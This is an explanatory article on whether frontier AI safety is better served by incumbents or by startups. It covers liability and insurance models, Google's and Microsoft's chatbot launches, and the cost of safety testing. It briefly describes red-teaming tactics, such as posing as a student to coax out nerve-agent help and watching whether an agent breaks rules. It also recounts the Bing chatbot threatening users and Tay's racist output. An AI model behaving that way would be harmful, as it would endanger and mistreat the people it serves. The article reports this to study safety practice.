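# Whether frontier AI safety depends on incumbents rather than startups winning the market

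## The claim and the companies it compares

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some companies that build them, such as Google's parent Alphabet, had already grown large in another business before they sold advanced AI. Others, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, started with a plan to build AI and money from backers. Some people worry that frontier models could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or act against their operators' instructions. They disagree about whether it matters which kind of company wins the market. Some argue that the public will be safer if the established companies win, because they have more money, more to lose and longer experience of regulators. Critics answer that the younger companies have led on safety, or that a market controlled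 by a few companies is itself a danger.

### Three claims in one

The position bundles together three claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

The *incumbency claim* is that a company with an older business to protect handles AI more carefully than a company without one, even if both have the same money and face the same rivals. The older company has advertisers, cloud customers and a reputation to lose, and it employs people who have dealt with regulators for years. In *Old Moats for New Models*, an essay on competition in generative AI, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj offer some support for this claim. They expect incumbents that have already built and demonstrated safety systems to test new models, audit released products and handle complaints more efficiently and credibly. But being better at safety work doesn't necessarily make a company want to do more of it.

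The *resources claim* is that only rich companies can afford adequate safety work. Azoulay and colleagues describe this work as expensive and note that companies seldom publish what they spend. They count delay as well as direct spending, because rigorous checks slow development. If the claim is right, safety work should depend on a company's budget, not its origin, so a startup with $50 billion should test as thoroughly as an incumbent with the same amount. A government could then address the problem by paying for testing, or doing it itself, without changing the market.

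The *concentration claim* is that a market with few companies is safer than one with many, because a company with fewer rivals is under less pressure to release early. It doesn't matter which companies they are, so a market split between OpenAI and Anthropic would meet the condition, while one with ten racing incumbents would not. Azoulay and colleagues observe that people often treat safety as the main argument against an open, competitive market in foundation models, the large models on which other firms build applications. But they worry that strict safety requirements might entrench the leaders, much as concentration among web service providers rose after Europe's privacy regulation, the GDPR, took effect.

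Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, argues for more rivals on grounds of innovation and national security, but part of the argument also applies to safety. A few developers making nearly identical systems would share vulnerabilities and blind spots, so a flaw in one product would probably be a flaw in most. Corrigan also cites AT&T, which invented the answering machine during its American telephone monopoly but kept the device off the market. Corrigan counts this as a harm of monopoly, but someone who wants dangerous models held back could read it as evidence that a dominant company is able to wait. However, AT&T waited to protect its existing business, and it would have had the same reason to withhold an invention that made people safer.

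Claims about incumbency, resources and market concentration need different comparisons. If Alphabet tests more thoroughly than a small startup, the cause could be its older business or its budget. Alphabet and Anthropic are both rich, so comparing them is better for studying incumbency, while comparing Anthropic with Cohere, a much smaller startup, is better for studying resources. Studying concentration requires comparing whole markets, or the same market at different times.

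### Incumbents, startups and market leaders

For this claim, an *incumbent* is a company that grew large in another business before it sold advanced AI. An *AI startup* is a company founded to build AI and first funded by outside backers, however large it is now. A *market leader* is a company that currently has the most capable models or the largest sales, whatever its origin.

Writers on the subject often don't distinguish incumbents from leading firms. Azoulay and colleagues predict that "incumbent firms" will control the market for foundation models, yet they also list OpenAI and Anthropic among the leading firms. Corrigan gives Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft as examples of incumbents, then names those four, Anthropic and OpenAI as the small set of well-funded companies driving the industry. Evidence that "leaders" behave well may therefore be evidence about startups such as OpenAI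 and Anthropic.

| Company | What it grew from | Class | Market leader in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Web search and advertising | Incumbent | Yes |
| Meta | Social networks | Incumbent | No |
| Microsoft | Software, later cloud computing | Incumbent | No |
| Alibaba | Online retail, later cloud computing | Incumbent | No |
| OpenAI | Non-profit laboratory, 2015 | AI startup | Yes |
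| Anthropic | Group of former OpenAI staff, 2021 | AI startup | Yes |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Elon Musk's AI venture, 2023 | AI startup by origin, now part of SpaceX | No |
| Mistral | Paris startup, 2023 | AI startup | No |
| Cohere | Toronto startup, 2019 | AI startup | No |
| Z.ai | Tsinghua University spin-off, 2019 | AI startup | No |
| DeepSeek | Chinese hedge fund, 2023 | AI startup, with a hedge fund behind it | No |

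Amazon, which sells its own Nova models, belongs with the incumbents. Alphabet is the only incumbent among the three market leaders in the table, so startups already hold much of the market that the claim concerns.

DeepSeek fits neither definition neatly. It grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses computer models to trade, and was initially funded by High-Flyer rather than venture investors. High-Flyer was an established business, but it had no mass-market brand or cloud customers to lose over a chatbot's bad output. The reasons behind the incumbency claim therefore barely apply to DeepSeek, so it belongs with the startups. Unlike most of them, it grew without outside investors pressing for a return.

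xAI has changed sides. Musk founded it as a startup, and in 2026 it became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed its shares in June, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) records, and by late November it had a market value of about $1.8 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX, Tesla Weigh Potential All-Stock Merger* (2026). Its launch business and satellite subscribers now stand behind whatever the AI division releases. If the incumbency claim holds, the same engineers should have grown more careful after the merger. That is a real test, but it has had less than a year to run. Alphabet went through something similar much earlier: its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, descends partly from DeepMind, a London startup that Google bought in 2014.

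OpenAI and Anthropic are very large for companies called startups. Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on 19 November 2026, their first day of trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). That price valued the company at $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*), but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, gives $1.5 trillion at the lower offer price of $83. The difference seems to come from the share count. By Lichtenberg's figures, Amazon's 1.94 billion shares make up 14.6% of the company, which implies about 13.3 billion shares, worth $1.3 trillion at $97. The higher valuation presumably includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. OpenAI, which is still private, reportedly raised money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion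 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

Sales have grown just as abruptly. Anthropic took in $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Stan. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter alone, against OpenAI's $10 billion. It also reports that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on access to language models, while OpenAI leads among consumers. Alphabet's revenue passed $400 billion in 2025, so investors are valuing the two largest startups like established technology giants on a fraction of the revenue. Anthropic also lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, much of it through a one-off accounting charge.

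Other startups are worth far less. A September 2025 funding round valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, roughly a hundredth of what Anthropic was worth a year later. An average across "startups" would mix companies that differ more from one another than Anthropic does from Meta.

### How the startups depend on the incumbents

Startups also rely on incumbents for computing power. Training and running frontier models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and three incumbents, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out most of that capacity through their cloud services.

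Anthropic is closely tied to the incumbents. Lichtenberg reports that at its listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia are also investors. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Together these commitments are about seven times its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Many customers also buy Anthropic's Claude models through an Amazon, Google or Microsoft account, and the cloud company keeps a fee. These sales made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in those nine months, up from 11% in 2023.

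All three cloud companies also sell their own AI. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned that they "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It added that they might put their own need for chips first, and might learn things about Anthropic's operations that would help them compete.

OpenAI has similar ties. Microsoft held roughly 27% of it after a reorganisation in October 2025. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell OpenAI's models alongside Anthropic's.

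These ties make it unclear what it would mean for incumbents to "win". If Anthropic outsells Gemini, Google loses customers to a company that rents its chips and pays it a commission. Google also held shares in Anthropic worth about $147 billion at the offer price. Azoulay and colleagues expected incumbents to confine newcomers to building applications on top of other companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic have built their own models, but they rent or buy the computing power and sell partly through the incumbents.

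The ties matter to the incumbency claim because a serious accident at Anthropic would also cost Amazon and Google money, which gives them a reason to care about its conduct even without votes. But their leverage may not favour caution. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), and such targets reward selling more and sooner. The ties also make the concentration claim harder to test. Companies that own parts of one another are not fully independent, so a simple count of developers overstates the number of independent rivals.

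### Safety practice and safety outcomes

*Safety practice* is what a developer does to find and reduce the harm its models could cause, before and after release. It includes much ordinary work, such as protecting private data and answering complaints, but arguments about frontier models are mostly about three activities.

Red-teaming is testing a model by trying to make it fail or do harm. A tester might pose as a chemistry student and ask a series of innocent-looking questions to coax the model towards a recipe for a nerve agent. Another might give the model a task on a computer network and watch whether it breaks the rules to finish. The developer then retrains the model, adds filters that block certain requests, or delays the release.

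In external testing, a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute or an independent evaluator such as the American non-profit METR examines the model. Outsiders have less reason than the company to overlook a fault. How much they can find and report depends on the company's terms, such as how many days they get before release, whether they may test the model with its safeguards switched off, and whether they may publish the results.

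A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A typical entry names a capability, such as giving a novice real help towards making a biological weapon, describes the test for it, and lists the protections the company must have before it releases a model that shows the capability. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Each company writes its own framework and can change it unless the law prevents it from doing so.

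*Safety outcomes* are the harms that follow from a model's existence and use. Good practice ought to improve them, but a company with better practice can still cause more harm. In an invented example, a careful company's model causes harm once in every 10 million uses, and a careless company's model once in every million. If people use the first model a billion times and the second 10 million times, the careful company causes 100 harmful incidents and the careless one 10. Counting incidents would wrongly rank the careless company as safer. Disclosure distorts the count further, because a company that searches hard for its own failures and publishes them will look worse than one that never searches. There are no outcomes to count for a catastrophe that has yet to happen, so practice is the only evidence.

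Most published comparisons measure practice. The Future of Life Institute, an American think tank, organises the 2026 AI Safety Index, in which seven outside experts graded nine companies using public data and the companies' own answers. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* lists the six categories: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for threats to humanity's survival), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Only the current harms category comes close to measuring outcomes. The nine companies are those in the table above, except Microsoft and Cohere.

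## What a company stands to lose from an accident

The usual reason for expecting incumbents to do more safety work is that they have more to lose from an accident. They have older businesses to protect, and more money that a court could award to victims. In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google staff asked executives about releasing the company's own chatbot. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai and AI head Jeff Dean gave a version of this argument, answering that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk". Gizmodo, covering the same meeting, contrasted Google with smaller startups that had little to lose.

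Reputation and liability can each deter a company on their own, since a scandal can drive customers away without a lawsuit, and a court can order damages even if customers stay. Formal models of reputation and of liability lead to different conclusions about which companies will be careful.

### Reputation and the less careful entrant

In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) modelled a market in which an incumbent has more reputation to lose than a new company. They use "incumbent" to mean a company that already has many users, whatever business it came from.

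Each company trains a linear regression, a simple statistical model, on examples. Each input has one answer that is most useful to users and another that is safest. A company chooses what share of the inputs it receives to label with the useful answers, and it labels the rest with the safe ones. A higher share makes the product more useful and less safe. A company's reputation suffers if its product strays from the safe answers by more than a certain limit, and the incumbent's limit is stricter. Each company makes its product as useful as it can within its limit, and all users choose the more useful product.

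The *market-entry threshold* is the smallest number of training examples the new company needs to match the incumbent's usefulness while staying within its own, looser safety limit. The first theorem assumes that the incumbent has unlimited data and the newcomer has no safety limit. The threshold is still finite, so the newcomer can win the users with a limited amount of data.

To see why, let L be the average squared difference between the useful answers and the safe ones. If an incumbent with unlimited data labels a share *a* of its examples with useful answers, its product misses the useful answers by (1 − *a*)²L and the safe ones by *a*²L. Suppose L is 1 and the incumbent's limit is 0.81. It then chooses *a* = 0.9, which leaves a usefulness error of 0.01. More data can't remove that error, because it comes from the safe answers in the training mix. The newcomer trains only on useful answers,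 so its error comes only from a shortage of data and keeps shrinking as it collects more. At some point it falls below 0.01. In general, if τ is the incumbent's limit, the newcomer needs a number of examples roughly proportional to

(√L − √τ)^(−2/ν)

where ν measures how quickly extra data reduces error. For language models, Jagadeesan and colleagues take ν to be 0.34. Tightening the incumbent's limit from 0.81 to 0.64 would raise its error from 0.01 to 0.04, and the newcomer would then need only about a sixtieth as much data.

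The newcomer's advantage shrinks under more realistic conditions, but it doesn't disappear. The newcomer needs about as much data as the incumbent when the incumbent's dataset is small. As that dataset grows, the amount the newcomer needs rises more slowly and eventually levels off. A newcomer with its own safety limit can still enter if that limit is looser than the incumbent's, but entry gets much harder as the limits converge. Halving the gap between the best performance each company could reach with unlimited data multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about eight, and by about 15 once the gap is small.

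Jagadeesan and colleagues find that the incumbent sells the safer product, but that its caution makes the product less useful and helps a less careful company take its users. They warn that this leads to "a race to the bottom for safety". Supporters of incumbents could cite that warning as a reason to protect them from less careful rivals. A regulator could also hold both companies to the same safety limit. That would remove the newcomer's advantage, but the newcomer would then struggle to catch an incumbent with far more data.

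Meta's experience in 2022 resembles the model. Three months before ChatGPT appeared, Meta released a chatbot called Blenderbot, which changed the subject when users asked about religion. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called it boring "because it was made safe", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). ChatGPT discussed religion freely and gained a million users in five days. But Blenderbot also made racist comments, so the precautions that made it dull hadn't made it fully safe, and ChatGPT may have been more popular because it was a better product.

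Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that incumbents are more careful, so their model can't show it. They defend the assumption on the grounds that some rules apply only to models trained with a great deal of computing power, and that heavy use makes failures more likely to come to light. Both reasons apply to OpenAI today as much as to Google, so the model supports a claim about large companies better than one about companies with an older business. The model also leaves open whether the newcomer survives. A newcomer that won most of the users would presumably attract the same scrutiny and have to tighten its own safety limit. Some safety work also makes a product more useful, as when a chatbot stops inventing medical advice, and a company gains nothing by being careless in those cases.

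### Liability and the judgment-proof firm

A *judgment-proof firm* is one whose assets are too small to pay for the worst harm it could cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens the threat of a lawsuit. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 in liability the same as one that brings $30,000, because either would take everything they have. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million in assets could cause billions in losses with a nuclear plant, so it may spend too little on safety and may build a plant that it shouldn't.

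Suppose an AI company has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in harm, and a $100 million precaution would halve that chance. This would cut the expected harm from $500 million to $250 million, so the precaution is well worth buying from the public's point of view. Whether the company buys it depends on its assets. The figures in the table apply if the company must pay for any harm it causes, up to the value of its assets, and cares only about its expected costs.

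| Company's assets | Expected liability without the precaution | Expected liability with it | Saving | Does the company buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million | No |
| $20 billion | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million | Indifferent |
| $50 billion or more | $500 million | $250 million | $250 million | Yes |

The smaller company could agree with every estimate in the example and still decline without being reckless, since it would be paying $100 million to save $10 million.

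However, the precaution can be worthwhile even for a company that couldn't pay for the whole disaster. In this example, $20 billion is enough. Shavell finds that the incentive to take care is stronger under a negligence rule, because a company that has taken proper care owes nothing even if an accident follows. If courts counted this precaution as proper care, buying it would remove the company's expected liability. The break-even point would fall to $10 billion, though the company with $2 billion would still not buy the precaution.

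The relevant distinction is between rich and poor companies. Mistral, at its September 2025 valuation of €11.7 billion, would pass the lower mark but not the $20 billion one. Anthropic, worth about $1.3 trillion, would buy the precaution for the same reason as Alphabet. No developer could pay the full damages from a large enough catastrophe. If a company had a 1% chance of causing a pandemic that did $20 trillion in harm, the public would gain from spending up to $100 billion to halve the risk. But the threat of liability would persuade a company worth $1.3 trillion to spend at most $6.5 billion.

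Even a company that could pay for all the harm it causes may not expect to have to. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies Shavell's argument to companies that sell legal help from AI, many of them young and short of funds. Their terms of service often limit what customers can claim, and customers who turned to AI because they couldn't afford a lawyer struggle to prove what caused their loss. The same obstacles would protect a rich company. In the $50 billion example, if the company expected to pay for less than 40% of the harm, the precaution would save it less than $100 million, and it would decline the precaution too. Current lawsuits over AI harm may settle what share companies have to pay.

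### What insurance or a bond would change

Compulsory insurance could make the company with $2 billion behave more like a rich one. Suppose the law requires it to buy cover for the full $50 billion, and the insurer charges the expected loss. The premium is $500 million without the precaution and $250 million with it. Spending $100 million on the precaution now saves the company $250 million in premiums, so it takes the precaution.

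The company wouldn't buy this insurance voluntarily, because its expected liability without insurance is only $20 million and 96% of the premium would cover losses it would never have to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) therefore argues that judgment-proof companies need a legal mandate. It reports that studies of environmental liability have found strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect, and that mandatory insurance can improve outcomes.

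If an insurer can't tell careful companies from careless ones, it must charge them the same premium, and a fully insured company has no financial reason to be careful. Shavell shows that compulsory insurance can then make companies less careful, because an uninsured company at least risks its own assets. His example is an insurer that can't judge how well an electricity company trains its nuclear plant operators. An AI insurer could easily confirm that a developer had run a particular test, but it would find it much harder to learn whether managers had ignored a worrying result.

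*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) uses nuclear power as a precedent to propose that frontier developers be liable for catastrophic accidents whether or not they were at fault, and be required to insure against them. Trout expects insurers to model the risks, monitor developers, advise them on prevention and lobby for stricter regulation. The proposal also caps the developer's liability, which would make the risk easier to insure but would still leave the developer with no financial reason to prevent harm beyond the cap.

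A bond is money that a company sets aside, or persuades a guarantor to promise, before it starts a risky activity. Governments demand bonds from oil and gas drillers, for example. In the AI example, a $20 billion bond from the company's own funds would put enough at stake to make the precaution worthwhile, but few startups could post one. Shavell describes a similar problem with minimum asset requirements. If a chemical plant had expected losses of $100,000 and a worst case of several million dollars, a $2 million requirement would exclude owners who could easily pay the expected cost. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) objects that both remedies can keep out companies with few assets even when their activity is worth having.

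Insurance would exclude fewer startups than a bond. With the precaution in place, the company with $2 billion could pay the $250 million premium, while one with $200 million would have to raise money or leave the market. A government worried about judgment-proof developers could therefore require insurance rather than hope that incumbents win, although the requirement would still favour companies with money.

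### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google's chatbot is the best-known example of an AI product that an incumbent held back. Two Google researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, developed the program, first called Meena and later LaMDA. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reports that the team asked to release it, even in a limited form. Managers refused because it didn't meet Google's principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager. Earlier controversies had left executives worried about the company's reputation and about search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in annual revenue.

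De Freitas and Shazeer left Google in late 2021 and founded Character, whose chatbots imitate real and fictional people. Shazeer later explained that "we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup". Google's caution had slowed one release and led two of its employees to found a less cautious competitor. The effect resembles the one in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, except that Character gained staff as well as users.

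Google had commercial reasons to wait as well. The Philadelphia Inquirer points out that a single chatbot answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's Ethical AI team before a bitter departure, told the newspaper that the company lacked a strong enough business incentive to risk its reputation. She expected this to change if Google came to see ChatGPT as a threat to its core business.

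According to a January 2023 New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red", and the company planned to unveil more than 20 products that year. In an internal presentation, Google made accuracy and safety priorities for its new chatbot search. For other products, it would try to curb hateful, dangerous or false output rather than prevent it. Google listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the main risks. A company concerned about lawsuits and regulators would probably rank these risks highly, but they are very different from the risk of AI helping someone make biological weapons.

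Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that Google lost $100 billion in market value after Bard made a factual error in a promotional demonstration. Google still opened Bard to the public the next month, even though a loss like this was supposed to make an incumbent careful. Investors may have been punishing Google less for the error than for seeming to fall behind Microsoft, in which case the loss would have encouraged Google to hurry.

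Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report based on 18 current and former workers and internal documents, describes the weeks before Google launched Bard. One employee found that Bard's advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, suggested that a score of 80 or 85% on fairness might be enough for a launch, while child safety would still require 100%. Members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation stating that Bard wasn't ready. People familiar with the matter said Gennai overruled it. Gennai replied that senior leaders had made the decision together after seeing an expanded list of risks, and that they had approved only a limited experiment with extra safeguards and disclaimers. Some people at Google also thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

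Much of this evidence comes from unhappy or anonymous staff, but Google's own statements before and after ChatGPT support it. Google's assets, brand and experience of regulators hardly changed between December and March, but waiting became riskier because ChatGPT threatened a search business worth $149 billion a year. Google had held back to protect that business, and now it had reason to release for the same purpose. A company's exposure to loss makes it careful only while it expects to lose more from an accident than from a delay.

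Google still showed some caution. In June 2024, it reportedly showed users fewer of the AI summaries above its search results after they made embarrassing mistakes, according to Axios' *Big tech companies trip in race to take AI mainstream* (2024). Microsoft delayed its Recall AI feature over privacy and security concerns. Axios notes that these problems came from known flaws, so the companies pulled back after public criticism rather than when they first learned of the flaws. Liz Reid, Google's head of Search, told staff that the company wouldn't hold back AI features because of "occasional problems", Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search* reports.

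### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

Microsoft had more reason than most companies to expect trouble from a chatbot. In 2016 it had withdrawn one called Tay within a day of its release, after users prompted it to produce racist messages. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, later described Tay as the event that pushed the company to work on such problems.

In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, that soon insulted and threatened users. It told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that his marriage was unhappy. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". But Microsoft had been testing an earlier version, called Sydney, outside the lab since late 2020. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) describes a November 2022 complaint on Microsoft's support forum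 in which a user in India quoted similarly hostile replies. Mollman couldn't confirm that the replies were authentic, and Microsoft didn't comment on them.

According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, OpenAI advised Microsoft early in 2023 not to rush GPT-4 into Bing without more training. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* gives the same account. The incumbent went ahead despite the startup's warning. OpenAI's motives were probably mixed, since Microsoft was about to compete with ChatGPT using OpenAI's own technology.

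A New York Times report excerpted in *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!* suggests why Microsoft hurried. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an internal email that it was an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about problems the company could fix later. He believed that the first company to introduce a product would win in the long run, and that its lead over rivals might be only weeks.

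Microsoft was an enormous company, but it had a small share of the search market. Bing stood to lose little from a bad chatbot and could take users from Google with a good one. Although Microsoft was an incumbent by origin, its position was closer to that of the newcomer in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model. How much a company has to lose can depend on the product as well as the company's finances, so a large company may risk very little in a market it is just entering.

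The damage was small and Microsoft reacted quickly. It had opened the chatbot to only a limited group of users. On 17 February it capped them at 50 chats a day and five turns per conversation, then raised the limits to 60 and six within days, according to the South China Morning Post. Correcting a chatbot after release is a reasonable way to handle rude replies, but it would be a poor way to handle a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

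### Companies with only one product

Critics of the incumbency claim argue that a startup has more to fear from a scandal because it has no other business to fall back on. Anthropic would lose most of its income if businesses stopped trusting Claude, while Alphabet would still have search, YouTube and Android if they stopped trusting Gemini. A large company can also treat fines as a running cost. A $1 billion fine would equal about 0.25% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue, but half the value of a startup worth $2 billion.

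This doesn't contradict the judgment-proof argument, because the two apply to accidents of different sizes. If an accident causes $1 billion of harm, the startup worth $2 billion can pay in full, so it has as much money at stake as Alphabet. It may well be more careful, because its founders and staff have much of their wealth and reputation tied to the company's survival. Shavell's model also allows for a risk-averse company, with assets just equal to the harm it might cause, presumably taking more care than is efficient. If the harm is $50 billion, the startup can lose only $2 billion, while Alphabet can lose more. Fear of ruin is a good deterrent against accidents that could ruin the company, but it is no stronger for a $50 billion accident than for a $2 billion one.

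A scandal does not always ruin a startup either. A Google employee told The Philadelphia Inquirer that OpenAI had "fewer sins to pay for" than the incumbents, and that the public tolerated more from it. ChatGPT routinely gave confident, wrong answers in its first months and still had an estimated 100 million monthly users by April 2023. A startup that is running out of money has even less to fear, since it may close anyway unless its next release succeeds.

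OpenAI and Anthropic are no longer startups with little to lose. Each is worth more than a trillion dollars and gets nearly all of its income from AI, so a serious accident could cost its shareholders an enormous sum, and it has no older business to fall back on. Based only on what they could lose, they have at least as much reason as Alphabet to prevent an accident. Smaller developers have less reason, as do companies of any size that think they have to move quickly.

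## What safety testing costs and who can afford it

Even a company with every reason to prevent an accident has to pay for safety testing. According to the resources claim, only rich companies can afford it, because finding out what a frontier model can do takes specialists, computing power and time. Developers rarely publish what this testing costs, but they describe much of it in system cards, the reports they issue with new models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares these reports for nine developers and adds survey answers from the five that responded.

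### Choosing threats and building tests

An assessment starts with a threat model, a plausible account of how an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe. The developer then sets a capability threshold, the point at which the model would make that catastrophe much more likely. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies, in which the most common threats are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research.

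Writing a safety framework takes a small team of specialists, who can borrow from frameworks that other companies have published. Magic, a startup that builds coding models, listed four threats with an illustrative threshold for each. METR found no capability thresholds in Nvidia's framework, though Nvidia is one of the richest companies in the world.

Building the tests costs more. OpenAI's biology tests for GPT-5.5 included 350 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments and 108 on laboratory protocols. OpenAI also needed human scores to compare with the model's, so 19 people with PhDs answered the protocol questions and 12 took another test.

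A developer can reuse a test on its next model, but only until models get nearly everything right. Anthropic reported that the latest models had already reached that point on nearly all standard hacking challenges. Harder tests can require rare materials. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a request to EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a test in which models must exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, EquiStamp's chief executive, said the company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running it.

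Running a test usually costs far less. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects prices for public tests of agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools.

| Test | What one evaluation involves | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Seven research-engineering tasks of up to eight hours each | $140–$840 |
| GAIA | Questions that require web browsing and other tools | $8–$2,829 |
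| MLE-Bench | One attempt at each of 75 machine-learning competitions | $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproducing 20 research papers | $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine tests, once each | $40,000 |

A single test run is weak evidence of how reliably an AI agent performs. On one test, agents' scores could fall from 60% to 25% when a task counted only if the agent completed it in all eight runs. Repeated runs matter even more when testing for dangerous abilities, because an attacker can keep trying and may need to succeed only once. Running the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000.

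Researchers have found shortcuts for question-and-answer tests that cut computing costs by a factor of 100 or more and still rank models in almost the same order. For agent tests, the best general shortcut cuts costs by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. A safety team also needs to know whether a model has crossed a threshold, which can't be determined from a ranking alone.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

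A model can fail a test because it refuses, lacks the right tools or has too little time. *Elicitation* means removing those obstacles to find out the most the model can do. Developers test versions trained without refusals, connect them to specialised software, and let them think longer and try repeatedly. OpenAI allowed 16 attempts at its professional-level hacking challenges when it tested GPT-5.5, and Meta allowed its Muse Spark model up to 30 attempts in another test.

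The main costs of safety testing are engineers' time and computing power. In simulated attacks on computer networks, the UK AI Security Institute let GPT-5.5 use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. Claude Opus 4.1 costs $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, so an attempt using all 100 million would cost between $1,500 and $7,500.

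Spending more doesn't guarantee a better result. On a web-browsing test, one agent cost $1,577 to run and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%. The difference came partly from the software around the model, so a skilled engineer may be worth more than a larger computing budget.

When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can retrain the model for a harmful purpose. The company should therefore run an extra test to find out what such retraining would achieve. OpenAI did this for biology and hacking with gpt-oss, whose weights it released, but not with GPT-5.5, whose weights it keeps private. DeepSeek and Mistral release the weights of their frontier models, but the Future of Life Institute found no public account of either company doing elicitation, which means trying to draw out a model's full capabilities.

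### Experts, trials and outside testers

Written tests miss much of what makes laboratory work difficult, so developers also ask experts to red-team their models. Anthropic used nine biology specialists and two chemistry specialists for Claude Opus 4.7. The specialists found the model good at drawing together published research, but weak at novel approaches and overconfident about whether its plans would work. If eleven specialists each worked ten days at an assumed $2,000 a day, they would cost $220,000. Developers may have more trouble finding specialists than paying them, because few people know enough about biological weapons to judge the model's answers.

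An *uplift trial* measures more directly whether a model helps people do harm. Researchers give some participants the model, give others only ordinary tools, and compare the results. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised uplift trial with novices doing laboratory work relevant to a biological threat. Some could use language models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rest had only the internet. A trial like this needs a laboratory, supervisors and enough volunteers to give a clear result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated Panoplia's trial and helped pay for it.

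The Future of Life Institute examined a flagship model from each of the nine companies, and none of them had reported a new uplift trial for that model. Anthropic had run trials on Opus 4.6 but not on Opus 4.7, and OpenAI had reported no randomised trial since GPT-5. Trials are slow compared with the pace of releases. Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro cited preliminary results from Panoplia's trial, but the Gemini model in that trial was already a generation old.

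A developer can avoid waiting for conclusive test results by assuming that its model is dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes several companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices building biological weapons. The developer saves the cost of more conclusive testing but then has to build safeguards that work.

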